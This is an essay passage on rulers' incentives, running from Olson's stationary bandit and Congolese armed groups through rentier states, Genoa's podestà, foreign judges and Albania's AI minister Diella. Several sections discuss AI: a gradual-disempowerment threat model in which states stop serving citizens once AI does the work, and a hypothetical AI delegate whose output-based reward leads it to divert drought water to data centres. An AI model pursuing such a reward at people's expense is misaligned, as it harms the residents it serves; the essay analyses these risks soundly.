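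Leaders sometimes have good reasons to seek treatment abroad. A poor country may lack the right specialist, and a president may fear that a local hospital will leak the diagnosis to rivals. But leaders who go abroad also lose touch with what their own hospitals are like. In 2017 Aisha Buhari, the wife of Nigeria's president, complained publicly that even the clinic at the presidential residence had no syringes. An AI delegate that had never been a patient would also lack firsthand experience of hospitals.

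The pandemic briefly removed the option of treatment abroad. Nigeria shut its airports to international passenger flights in March 2020, and Buhari's chief of staff died of Covid-19 in Lagos the next month. Boss Mustapha, who had been secretary to the government for more than two years, told legislators that he had not known how bad the health system was until he began leading the national response to the pandemic.

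Officials were now both informed and frightened, but no lasting change in spending followed. Nigeria still gives health only around 5 percent of its federal budget, against the 15 percent that African governments promised in 2001. In London, Parliament could vote for sewers while its members could still smell the sewage, and Bazalgette's plan was ready. A hospital system takes many years to build, and Nigerian officials could fly abroad again once the country's airports reopened to international flights in September 2020.

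## Rulers who profit from the prosperity of the ruled

A president whose income depends on how much his people produce may want good clinics at home even if he flies to London for his own treatment. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) used this "encompassing interest" to explain why even a ruler who started out as a thief might build roads and punish murderers.

Olson's puzzle came from a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy, who believed that a king owns his country and so looks after it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson disliked the conclusion but couldn't deny that the owner of a country would want it to be productive.

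### From roving to stationary bandits

He found an answer while reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits. Most residents apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits, even though the bandits soon left and Feng kept taxing residents year after year.

A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit strong enough to hold a territory does better by taking part of what people produce and keeping other thieves out. His subjects then have a reason to plant, save and build, and he gets a share of the results. He also gains by forbidding murder, since it leaves him fewer people to tax, and by providing public goods such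 as courts and roads whenever they raise his revenue by more than they cost.

Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit and compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher looks after his cattle only as long as they are worth the expense, and the same is true of this ruler and his subjects.

### How much a selfish ruler spends

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a model. Let *t* be the tax rate and *G* the ruler's spending on public goods. *Y*(*G*) is what the society could produce with those goods if there were no tax, and *r*(*t*) is the share of this that people still produce under the tax. The ruler chooses *t* and *G* to make his net gain as large as possible:

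*t* × *r*(*t*) × *Y*(*G*) − *G*.

Suppose that *r* = 1 − *t*, so a tax of 50 percent halves output, and that *Y* = 8√*G*. Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 1/2, where *t* × (1 − *t*) reaches its maximum of 1/4. The ruler's net gain is then 2√*G* − *G*. One more unit of spending brings him about 1/√*G* in revenue and costs him 1, so he stops spending at *G* = 1.

The society could now produce 8, but the tax reduces this to 4. The ruler collects 2, spends 1 on public goods and keeps 1, which leaves 2 for everyone else. If he could raise money without discouraging work, and wanted to maximize output minus spending on public goods, he would set *G* at 16. The selfish ruler provides only a sixteenth of that, though in this example people would produce nothing without public goods.

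He stops so early because he pays the full cost of public goods but receives only half of the extra income. Olson's rule is that a ruler stops spending when the last dollar raises national income by the reciprocal of his share. That is two dollars for a share of one half and three dollars for a share of one third. The same rule makes small interest groups dangerous. A lobby that represents 1 percent of the economy has a reason to seek favours until they cost society a hundred times what its members gain.

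### Rulers who also earn a living

A ruling majority has a broader stake than an autocrat, because its members also earn wages and profits that a high tax would reduce. Let *F* be the ruling group's share of market income. In the same example, the group chooses *t* and *G* to maximise

(1 − *t*) × (*F* + (1 − *F*) × *t*) × *Y*(*G*) − *G*.

The best tax rate for the group is (1 − 2*F*) / (2 × (1 − *F*)), where *F* is its share of market income, as long as this raises enough to pay for the public goods. An autocrat with no market income sets a rate of 1/2. A group that earns a quarter of market income chooses 1/3. Once the group earns a third or more, it taxes at 1/4 and spends all the revenue on public goods. McGuire and Olson call such a group a "super-encompassing" interest.

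| Ruler's share of market income | Tax rate | Public goods | Actual output | Ruler's surplus from taxes | Everyone's income after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One quarter | 1/3 | 1.78 | 7.11 | 0.59 | 4.74 |
| One third or more | 1/4 | 2.25 | 9 | 0 | 6.75 |

A group could therefore govern fairly well without caring about anyone outside it. But the model assumes a single tax rate for everyone and public goods that benefit everyone, so it doesn't rule out a majority building drains only on its own streets. Greedier rulers also don't always spend less on public goods. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, found that heavy taxation can shrink the tax base so much that a ruler spends more on these goods to recover some of the loss.

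Adding a well-meaning local government doesn't help the subjects of a selfish ruler in this model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, considered a province that may elect its own government and levy extra taxes for extra public goods. The autocrat's tax is already so high that a further tax would cost residents more than the extra public goods would bring them, so a province that cared only about its residents would not levy one. In the example above, a small extra tax would reduce output by as much as the extra public goods raised it, leaving residents poorer by the full amount of the tax.

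### A stake without hardship

The autocrat in the table loses half of any fall in taxable income, even if he shares none of his subjects' hardships. He can drink imported water and send his children to school in Switzerland. If a decision costs each of a million people 10 dollars of taxable income, he loses 5 million dollars, whereas the earlier official, who was only exposed to the harm, lost 10 dollars.

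The same ruler is indifferent to harms that don't reduce his revenue. Pollution that kills people soon after they retire costs him nothing, and if he pays their pensions, it saves him money. An ageing king who breathed the same air would have a reason to clean it up. The selfish ruler may also tolerate harms that do reduce output. If a vaccine programme costs $3 million and adds $5 million to national income, his half of the gain is only $2.5 million, so he leaves people unvaccinated.

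### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Olson relied mostly on historical anecdotes, because bandits who become kings seldom leave records of their early years. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied eastern Congo, where the state had lost control of much of the territory and armed groups were still becoming governments. His team reconstructed the history since 1995 of 239 villages and 411 mining sites. They spent a week in each village, interviewing households and training local people who knew its history. The data depend on memory, so exact dates and amounts may be wrong.

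One group in the region, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages and taxed more than 38,000 adults. It had its own anthem and conducted a census. It also charged businesses a 10 percent turnover tax, which it set to compete with the official government's rate.

Two changes in world prices let researchers test what drew such groups to a place. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used the mineral coltan, and speculation drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe asset. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it from the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A miner's daily output of gold weighs at most about ten grams, and miners often swallow it to hide it from the tax collector.

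Attacks on coltan areas rose steeply in 2000 as armed groups fought over the mines. But the groups also settled at the mines, set up customs posts and protected the people working there. They did so mainly near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out. When the price of gold rose, customs posts were useless, so armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect what people owed.

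Whether the villagers gained depended on who was in charge. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by the number of cattle purchases, weddings and people moving in. Villages did better under militias, or under members of the Congolese army running their own rackets, than with no such ruler, but they did no better under groups that represented foreign interests. He got a similar result for militias and foreign groups when he used a 2003 peace agreement, which made many of them withdraw, to separate cause from effect.

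This is a problem for a purely selfish version of Olson's theory, since the foreign groups also collected taxes and provided security at the mines in 62 percent of the years they controlled them, about as often as the militias. Sánchez de la Sierra argues that militias and army units gave some weight to the villagers' welfare, so the villagers kept more of the gains. If he is right, an encompassing interest produced order, but people needed some care from their rulers to benefit from it. However, the foreign groups were also much more violent, which could explain the difference even if the militias and army units cared nothing for the villagers.

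### When a bandit expects to leave

A stationary bandit who is about to lose his territory has the same incentives as a roving one. Suppose a mill is worth $100,000 and pays $5,000 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years would collect $50,000 by taxing it, so he gains more by seizing it. Taxing it is more profitable only if he expects to rule for more than 20 years, or longer still if he prefers to have the money soon.

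Olson thought this gave subjects a sincere reason to say "long live the king". It also gave them a reason to accept hereditary rule, since a king who wants to leave his son a rich country plans further ahead. But no court can hold an autocrat to a promise not to seize property, and people who fear seizure invest less. Olson concluded that autocracies rarely perform well for more than a generation. Elected leaders often hold power for less time than autocrats, but in a secure democracy the courts that protect property remain after they leave.

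*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) tests how a shorter time horizon affected the FDLR, an armed group descended from forces responsible for the 1994 Rwandan genocide. By 2009 the FDLR controlled most of a Congolese chiefdom about the size of Rhode Island. In the villages it ruled there, it collected about $500 per village each year in poll taxes, six times what it took by pillage, and it ran courts in 94 percent of them. It had weak ties to the villagers and a reputation for great brutality elsewhere, so affection is unlikely to explain its restraint.

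In March 2009, 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers attacked the chiefdom. They drove the FDLR into a nearby forest but couldn't protect the villages from raids. The FDLR's pillaging of its former subjects rose by 350 percent, while its pillaging of other villages didn't change. A former fighter from the region said that armed men who prefer to pillage do so "because they know they cannot stay".

The comparison covers only 18 villages in a single chiefdom, so some other local change could have contributed. Henn and colleagues checked whether the raids were retaliation or fighting with the army, and concluded that they weren't. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues add in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that the rebels did not turn to plunder where the state negotiated with them instead. But negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

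### Growth that threatens the ruler

A ruler who expects to stay in power may still keep his country poor on purpose. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted power more than revenue. He adds that a stationary bandit, who has more to lose than a roving one, may resist reform for fear that richer and freer subjects will overthrow him.

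Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed this fear into a theory in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). Suppose a railway would raise a ruler's income from 100 to 110 a year, but would also help his opponents organise, raising his risk of losing power from 2 to 3 percent a year. His expected time in power would fall from 50 years to about 33, and his expected total income from 5,000 to about 3,700. So he blocks the railway, although it would make the country richer and he would get a share of the gain.

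Acemoglu and Robinson expect rulers to hold back development mainly when they are neither very secure nor under strong competition. A very secure ruler can build railways safely, while one with strong rivals may lose power if he doesn't build them. They point to the rulers of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary, who held back industry and railways because they feared the political consequences. An encompassing interest therefore gives a ruler a reason to want growth only if he expects to still be in power to tax it.

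### When the money comes out of the ground

Olson's ruler looks after his subjects because his revenue depends on their work. If he instead received a fixed sum *R* from oil and nothing from taxes, he would maximise *R* − *G*, where *G* is his spending on public goods, and the best *G* would be zero. In practice he would spend whatever it took to pump the oil and stay in power, but he would have no financial reason to build a school.

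Few governments are in quite that position, because most could also tax their people. According to the model, a ruler with both sources of income should provide the same amount of public goods as he would with taxes alone, because adding *R* to his tax revenue doesn't change what he earns from one more unit of public goods. In the earlier example, he would still set *G* at 1 and collect his surplus of 1. Oil money alone doesn't explain why a ruler would neglect his people, so something else must discourage him from investing in them.

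One possibility is that collecting taxes takes effort he could use elsewhere. When coltan prices rose in Congo, armed groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they ran in villages near coltan mines, presumably because a customs post at the mine paid better. Oil also gives a ruler more to lose if he loses power. If oil brings him 100, and educating his people would earn him 1 in taxes but raise his chance of losing power by 2 percentage points, the schools would cost him 2 in expected oil income, more than they earn him.

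Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on such income a rentier state, and they call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the resource curse. The evidence for the curse is mixed. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both desperately poor around 1970. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person and the same autocrat stayed in power. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

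Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to neglect their people unless the rulers see a threat to their own survival that welfare spending could reduce. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and treats its citizens very well, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil.

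### Could AI labour have the same effect?

Several writers argued in 2025 that AI could make governments and companies as independent of people as an oil state is of its citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways people keep large institutions serving them. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also do it without intending to, because economies and states need their labour. If AI does most of the work, states will rely on taxes on AI profits and have little incentive to represent their citizens.

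This doesn't require a rebellion by machines or a sudden leap in their abilities. Each company replaces workers because its competitors do, then uses its profits to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence while growing richer, living on dividends or state payments as AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though total output is enormous.

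Drago and Laine call the loss of incentives the "intelligence curse" and apply it to companies too. Technology firms have offered free meals and laundry to attract programmers, and they would have no reason to if software did the programming. They expect this curse to be stronger than the one that comes with oil, because an oil state still needs people to manage it and serve in its army, while AI and robots could do both jobs. A country also can't run out of AI as it can run out of oil.

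In the model, this is a more serious change than finding oil. Oil adds a second source of revenue but leaves workers as productive as before, so a ruler could still profit from educating them. If AI does every job better and more cheaply, educating a worker adds almost nothing to output. The ruler would still pay for public goods that make AI more productive, such as power lines and courts that enforce contracts between companies.

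A common reply is that some jobs will always go to humans. Parents, for example, will want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents' wishes don't give anyone a reason to fund the schools. Parents could pay for teachers themselves if they had the money, but most people get their money from work. Companies also need customers, and Drago and Laine accept that markets have served people partly because people do the buying. But companies can also sell to governments, to the owners of AI and to each other. How far wages would fall also depends on whether people could still gain by trading with AI systems that were better than them at everything.

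A better reply is that a very rich government could keep its people comfortable at little cost, so even rulers who cared only slightly about them might do so. If output grew a hundredfold, 1 percent of the new output would be enough to double everyone's present income. Equatorial Guinea is a reason not to rely on this, because its government let many children die even though it could afford to save them with its oil revenue. The 1 percent would also buy much less if AI systems had driven up the price of land and energy.

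Democracy offers a further defence, since voters can demand a share of the output whether or not anyone needs their labour. McGuire and Olson's result supports this, because it doesn't require market income to come from wages. A voting majority that owned a third of the economy through shares in AI companies would still have a reason to tax lightly and pay for useful public goods. But shares have value only while the state enforces their owners' rights, and a ruler with automated police might stop enforcing them. Norway's government depends on officials and soldiers who could refuse to help a dictator take the oil money, but AI could replace them as well.

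*Position* (2026) urges governments to pass a tax on AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Its argument about timing is sensible, though it overstates the danger when it describes most people in Oman as living in abject poverty. But the tax would itself make the state depend on AI for revenue instead of on its people. It would protect citizens only if the law also fixed what the state owed them and they kept enough power to enforce it.

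An encompassing interest doesn't require a body, so designers could give an AI delegate something like that interest by rewarding it for a town's total output. While people produce most of that output, a delegate running the waterworks would have a reason to keep them healthy. If data centres came to produce most of it, the same reward would favour using the water to cool them, even in a drought.

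## Choosing outsiders because they have no stake

A judge who owned shares in one of those data centres should not decide whether it gets the town's water. Lawyers have long held that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Under this principle, the personal stake that Madison and Taleb wanted decision-makers to have can disqualify someone from deciding.

English courts apply the principle strictly. In 1610 Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that London's College of Physicians could fine unlicensed doctors and keep half the money. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in the company. Nobody thought the shares had influenced him, but the Lords wanted to avoid even the appearance of bias.

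Locke and Madison, who both thought lawmakers should live under their own laws, accepted this principle too. Locke thought people needed government partly because, without it, everyone judges their own quarrels and favours themselves and their friends. Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* that no man is allowed to judge his own cause because "his interest would certainly bias his judgment". He added that legislators do this constantly. When they pass a law about debts, for example, the creditors and debtors among them are parties to the case.

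The two ideas conflict less than they seem to. A shared stake is most useful when a decision affects everyone alike, because a water commissioner who drinks the town's water gains and loses along with everyone else. An outsider is most useful when people are competing for the same thing, since a judge who owns canal shares gains if one side wins. Many stakes are mixed, though. A commissioner who lives on the street with the oldest pipes has a good reason to want clean water for the town and a bad reason to replace those pipes first.

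Sometimes no human outsider is available. In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could cancel pay rises for federal judges, including the justices themselves. The Court heard the case because every other federal judge had the same interest in it, and it sided with the judges for two of the four years in dispute. An AI delegate has no salary, so it would not have had that interest.

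### Plato's guardians and Rousseau's lawgiver

Plato went further than most in removing private interests from government. In the *Republic*, the soldiers and rulers of his ideal city, whom he called guardians, own no land or money. They eat together, live in quarters that anyone may enter, and receive just enough food each year from the other citizens. They also have no private families, because nurses raise all their children together and no parent knows which child is theirs. Plato feared that guardians with property would become landlords and treat the citizens as enemies.

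But he still wanted rulers who believed that whatever was good for the city was good for them. He compared a well-run city to a body, which feels pain as a whole when one finger is hurt. He hoped that taking away the guardians' private stakes would leave them with only the stake they shared with the city.

Aristotle replied in the *Politics* that people look after what is their own and neglect what they share with many others. He argued that if all citizens share the same thousand sons, they will neglect them all, and that a boy would be better off as somebody's real cousin than as a son in Plato's sense. The congressmen who opposed the draft only while it could take their own sons are some evidence for his view.

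In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau's outsider is the lawgiver who drafts a new state's first laws. The ideal lawgiver would be an intelligence that understands every human passion without feeling any of them. Its happiness would not depend on ours, but it would be willing to work for ours. It would care about the people without having any exposure or encompassing interest. Rousseau concluded that it would take gods to give people laws.

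Rousseau therefore limited what a human lawgiver could do. The lawgiver drafts the laws but holds no office and commands nobody, since a lawgiver with power could write laws to serve his own passions. The draft becomes law only if the people approve it in a free vote. As a warning, he cited the ten men whom Rome appointed to write its laws and also allowed to govern, and who became tyrants.

An AI delegate resembles Rousseau's lawgiver more closely than most people do, although it would have to be shown that the AI is willing to work for others' happiness. On Rousseau's terms, it could draft the rules on breaks for pregnant workers, but a legislature would have to vote on them. That vote protects people only if the voters understand the draft. Rousseau doubted that ordinary people could follow a lawgiver's reasoning, and he approved of lawgivers who claimed that their laws came from the gods,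 so the vote is a weak safeguard.

### The podestà of Genoa

Rousseau noted that Greek cities often asked foreigners to draft their laws, and that Italian republics later did the same. Many medieval Italian cities also hired foreigners to govern, which he would not have allowed. Each of these officials, called a podestà ("power"), came from another city and usually served for a year as judge, administrator and military commander.

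*Building a State* (Greif, 2006) explains how the office worked in Genoa. Two clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, dominated the city and fought civil wars over the post of consul. In 1194 the German emperor Henry VI demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute and threatened to set up a rival government, so the emperor's agent proposed a podestà, and both clans joined the campaign. When the podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose a successor without consulting the emperor, and they kept the office for about 150 years.

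Historians disagree about why the podestà system brought peace. Some think the podestà was a good administrator and the clans cooperated because they benefited. But they would also have benefited from cooperating under the consuls, and they fought anyway. Others think the podestà had enough soldiers to impose peace, but then he could have made himself dictator, and no podestà ever tried.

Greif argues that the podestà was useful because he was weaker than either clan. He had enough soldiers to tip the balance in a war between them, and he would help a clan under attack as long as it also fought. The attacking clan couldn't easily bribe him to change sides, because once it had won, it would be much stronger than he was and could refuse to pay. His salary was therefore worth more to him than a promised bribe.

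A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how much difference a weak podestà can make. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total fighting strength, and the winning clan takes all of the city's income. In peacetime each clan gets half. The attacking clan has a strength of 10, the podestà has a strength of 4, and a war costs the attacking clan 10.

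| Rival clan's strength | City's income | Attacker's income in peace | Expected from attacking, no podestà | Expected from attacking, with podestà |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 53 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 67 | 49 |
| 3 | 200 | 100 | 144 | 108 |

Evenly matched clans keep the peace without a podestà. If one clan's strength falls to 6, its rival gains by attacking unless there is a podestà. He can still prevent an attack if that strength falls to 3, but only just. If the city's income then doubles, the prize also doubles while the cost of war stays at 10, so the rival gains by attacking despite him.

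### What the city used instead of a local stake

Genoa took great care to stop the podestà from acquiring local interests, and gave him other reasons to behave well:

- His term was short. Afterwards he and his soldiers had to leave, and they could not return for several years.
- Neither he nor his close relatives could marry in Genoa, buy property, do business there or even socialise with the Genoese. Because each clan dominated part of the city, he moved between districts until Genoa built him a residence.
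- He was well paid, but only if no clan dominated the city when his term ended. Some Italian cities also held back part of the salary, or took a deposit, until they had reviewed his conduct.
- The review, known as the *sindacato*, kept him in Genoa for fifteen days after his term while auditors examined what he had done. He had to pay any fines before he left.
- Many cities hired podestàs, so a good record helped him find his next post. Genoa also had to think of its reputation, because good candidates would avoid a city that didn't pay.

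A clan that controlled the choice of podestà could have picked a friend, so a council with members from each district chose him, under the outgoing podestà's supervision. The city also required its assembly of full citizens to approve major policies, and in 1229 it wrote down its laws to leave less to anyone's discretion.

So the podestà had no stake in the quarrel between the clans, but he had a great deal to gain or lose from how the city judged his work. Genoa had replaced exposure with penalties and rewards, which it could design to be the same whichever clan was in the right.

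Greif estimates that under this system the city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 percent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 percent between 1160 and 1191. The earlier period included most of the civil wars, so any lasting truce might have raised growth. Pisa also had a podestà from 1190 but did not insist on an outsider. Its first podestà was a count from a local family, and by 1199 a rival clan, the Visconti, controlled the office. Pisa turned to outsiders only after the two families went to war in 1237.

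### A caretaker with no reason to reform

Genoa's arrangement restrained the clans without weakening them. They went on fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and teaching their sons to take revenge. Vendetta killings happened even during worship, so clans asked the pope for permission to build family churches. Rich families outside the clans eventually formed their own armed factions. By 1339 the system had collapsed, and over the next 200 years Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars.

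According to Greif, the podestà had no incentive to change any of this. Breaking up the clans would have taken decades, and he was leaving within the year. His pay also gave him a reason to keep both clans strong, because if one became too weak, the other might take over. Olson's hereditary king, who hopes to leave his son a rich country, would have had more reason to plan ahead. But most people in Genoa with that kind of stake in the city's future belonged to a clan or depended on one, which is why the city had hired an outsider.

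Still, 150 years is a long time for a constitution to last. The podestà did well at keeping rivals from fighting, a task that suits an outsider, but failed at one that needed somebody with a long-term interest in the city.

### Foreign judges in the Pacific

Hiring outsiders to judge is still common. Foreign judges sit on domestic courts in more than 50 jurisdictions, according to *An Introduction to Foreign Judges on Domestic Courts* (Dziedzic and Young, 2023). They are especially common in the Pacific. *When judging meets development* (Dziedzic, 2022) reports that since 2000, foreigners have made up more than three-quarters of the judges on the higher courts of nine island states, including Fiji, Samoa and Tonga.

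Governments that appoint foreign judges usually say they have too few qualified citizens, but in a small country impartiality is also a reason. A local judge may well have gone to school with one party or be related to the other. Even so, some states are moving away from foreign judges, and local judges are now the majority on the main trial courts of Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

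Foreign judges may have no stake in the cases they hear but still have a large stake in keeping their jobs. Many serve short terms that the government can renew, and the government is often a party in their courts, so a judge who wants another term has a reason to please it. A podestà had to leave when his term ended, so he couldn't earn a second one by doing favours.

Foreign aid agencies pay some of these judges, often far more than their local colleagues earn, which gives the agencies influence too. Dziedzic notes that some judges have had to leave because a donor stopped paying, sometimes without giving a reason. She recommends longer terms with legal protection, and arrangements between courts. New Zealand's District Court, for example, has lent Vanuatu's Supreme Court a judge for two or three years at a time since 2004. Such a judge has a job to return to, so depends less on whoever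 decides whether to renew the appointment.

A foreign judge can also be easy to attack. In 2022 Kiribati's government suspended David Lambourne, an Australian judge on its High Court, and tried to deport him. The Court of Appeal, made up of retired New Zealand judges, blocked the deportation, and the government then suspended those judges too. Lambourne told The Nation that being foreign "makes me an easy target". The magazine reports similar crises in Fiji and Nauru.

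Lambourne was not a complete outsider, since he had lived in Kiribati for many years and was married to the leader of the opposition. Precautions that keep outsiders impartial also tend to limit how well they know the country. Genoa's ban on marriage would have excluded Lambourne, but it would also have excluded most people who knew Kiribati well. Dziedzic points out that judges who only visit or stay briefly have little chance to learn how local law works in practice.

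### Leaving Hong Kong's top court

Hong Kong invites senior judges from other places with English-style law to sit on its Court of Final Appeal for three-year terms. The Chief Executive, the city's leader, can extend a term only on the Chief Justice's recommendation (Hong Kong Judiciary, *Term of non-permanent CFA judge extended*, 2026). Politicians therefore have less control over renewals than they do in many Pacific countries.

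In October 2020, a few months after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the overseas panel had 14 members (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2020). Two serving British judges, Robert Reed and Patrick Hodge, resigned in March 2022. They said the government had "departed from values of political freedom and freedom of expression" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022). Three Australian judges said at the same time that they would stay and support their colleagues' independence.

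More judges left in 2024, though not all in protest. Jonathan Sumption resigned in June and said that Hong Kong was "slowly becoming a totalitarian state" (South China Morning Post, *What is Hong Kong’s overseas judge appointment system*). Lawrence Collins resigned with him but said he still had full confidence in the court (RTHK, *2 overseas non-permanent CFA judges resign*, 2024). In September Nicholas Phillips, aged 86, became the fifth to leave that year, citing personal reasons (The Standard, *Fifth foreign judge to quit Hong Kong's final appeal court*, 2024).

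Robert French, one of the three Australians who had stayed, resigned in April 2025. SBS's *'Arguably cosmetic'* reports that he praised the integrity of the remaining foreign judges but called their role "increasingly anachronistic and arguably cosmetic". By October 2026 five overseas judges remained. The Chief Executive had accepted a recommendation to appoint a sixth, the retired New Zealand judge Terence Arnold, subject to the legislature's consent, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *新西兰退休法官区诺德获荐任 港终院海外法官增至六人* (2026).

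Hong Kong's government presents the overseas judges as evidence that its courts are independent. Critics use the phrase "judge-washing", which LawFuel's *Sir Terence Arnold Heads for Hong Kong’s Top Court* (2026) repeats, to suggest that respected foreigners make the system look better than it is. Both may be right. A judge from Wellington probably has no personal interest in who wins a Hong Kong case, but he has to apply Hong Kong's laws, including any that are oppressive.

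Reputation also affects these judges differently from a podestà, who wanted to impress the cities that might hire him next. A retired British judge cared mostly about his reputation in Britain, so he had a reason to leave when opinion there turned against Hong Kong. He could go home, while local judges and the people whose cases they heard had to live with whatever happened next. In Hirschman's terms, a public resignation like Sumption's is both exit and voice. It draws attention to a problem, but the court loses a judge who was willing to complain about it.

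### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would help to clean up government contracts. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, citing the *New York Times*, reports his argument that Albania is "a country of cousins", where complete fairness is difficult. An Italian commune might have given the same reason for hiring an outsider as its podestà.

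Diella's actual work has been more modest. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot, and it helps people apply online for government documents and services without dealing with an official who might want a bribe. Koha also mentions a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI ministry with making contract decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which in August 2026 still described Diella's role in judging bids as a plan, with details to follow.

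It is also doubtful that Diella is legally a minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the decrees behind the appointment. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 but held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The announcement of the ruling, in Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026), adds that the case did not involve an actual constitutional office-holder. Veritas describes Diella as a structure under the prime minister's own responsibility.

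AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, runs the government's computer systems. In December 2025 prosecutors announced that its director and deputy director were under house arrest on suspicion of helping a criminal group rig contracts. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged both with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. They had also charged two owners of technology companies. IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes alleged kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes.

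These accusations are unproven. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the four by August, and in September the agency was still under investigation, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The contract to develop Diella is not among those prosecutors suspect. Nobody has accused Diella itself of favouring anyone, and it has had little opportunity to do so.

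### Diella and the podestà compared

| Safeguard | Podestà in Genoa | Diella |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A council with members from every district | The prime minister |
| Term | Usually one year | As long as the government wants it |
| Local ties | Strict bans for him and his close relatives | None of its own, but local officials built and run it |
| Staff | Brought his own judges and soldiers, who left with him | A state agency whose heads face charges |
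| Pay | High, and conditional on the balance between clans | None to withhold |
| Review | Fifteen days of auditing, with fines | The government promises auditable decisions |
| Reputation | Needed a good record to get his next post | No next post to lose |

Diella has fewer local ties of its own than any podestà did, because it has no relatives and can't marry into a clan. But a podestà arrived with his own judges, and Genoa made his soldiers leave with him, because an impartial magistrate with partial staff would have been of little use. Diella depends for its software, instructions and data on Albanian officials, who do have local relatives.

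Corruption can also happen before a bid reaches the system. Suppose three companies bid €10 million, €11 million and €13 million for a contract, and someone threatens the lowest bidder until it withdraws. A perfectly fair AI evaluator that saw only the paperwork could not detect the threat, so it would choose the €11 million bid and the public would pay €1 million more. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case suspect similar coercion. They believe that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

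Pay and reputation can't motivate Diella, so of the things that kept a podestà honest once he had no local stake, only the review remains. An AI system is easier to review, because auditors can test it in ways no magistrate would have tolerated. They could give it the same bids again with the companies' names swapped and see whether the winner changed, or run thousands of invented tenders before it judged a real one. Genoa's auditors had only fifteen days and whatever people were willing to tell them. But the council that chose the podestà drew its members from every district, while the government whose contracts Diella is supposed to judge both appointed it and provided its software. If that government also chooses the auditors, the review won't be independent.

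## What harms people but not AI systems, and what harms both

Diella runs on computers that need electricity, so a long power cut would stop it, but a flu epidemic would not. Whether stopping counts as a loss for an AI system depends on what the system is.

### Weights, running copies and families of models

Training a language model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that can sit unused on a disk. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto chips and starts a process, and thousands of these running copies may work at once. Companies also replace each model with a successor from the same family. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) treats the weights, the running copy and the model family as possible meanings of a model's "I", along with the model's goal and its preferences.

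| What "I" refers to | When it ends | What an identical copy would be |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | When no copy of those exact numbers exists | The same self |
| Running copy | When the process stops, even if someone saved the conversation | Somebody else |
| Family of models | When no member is left | Part of the same self |
| Goal | When no system pursues it | The same self |
| Preferences | When nothing has them | The same self |

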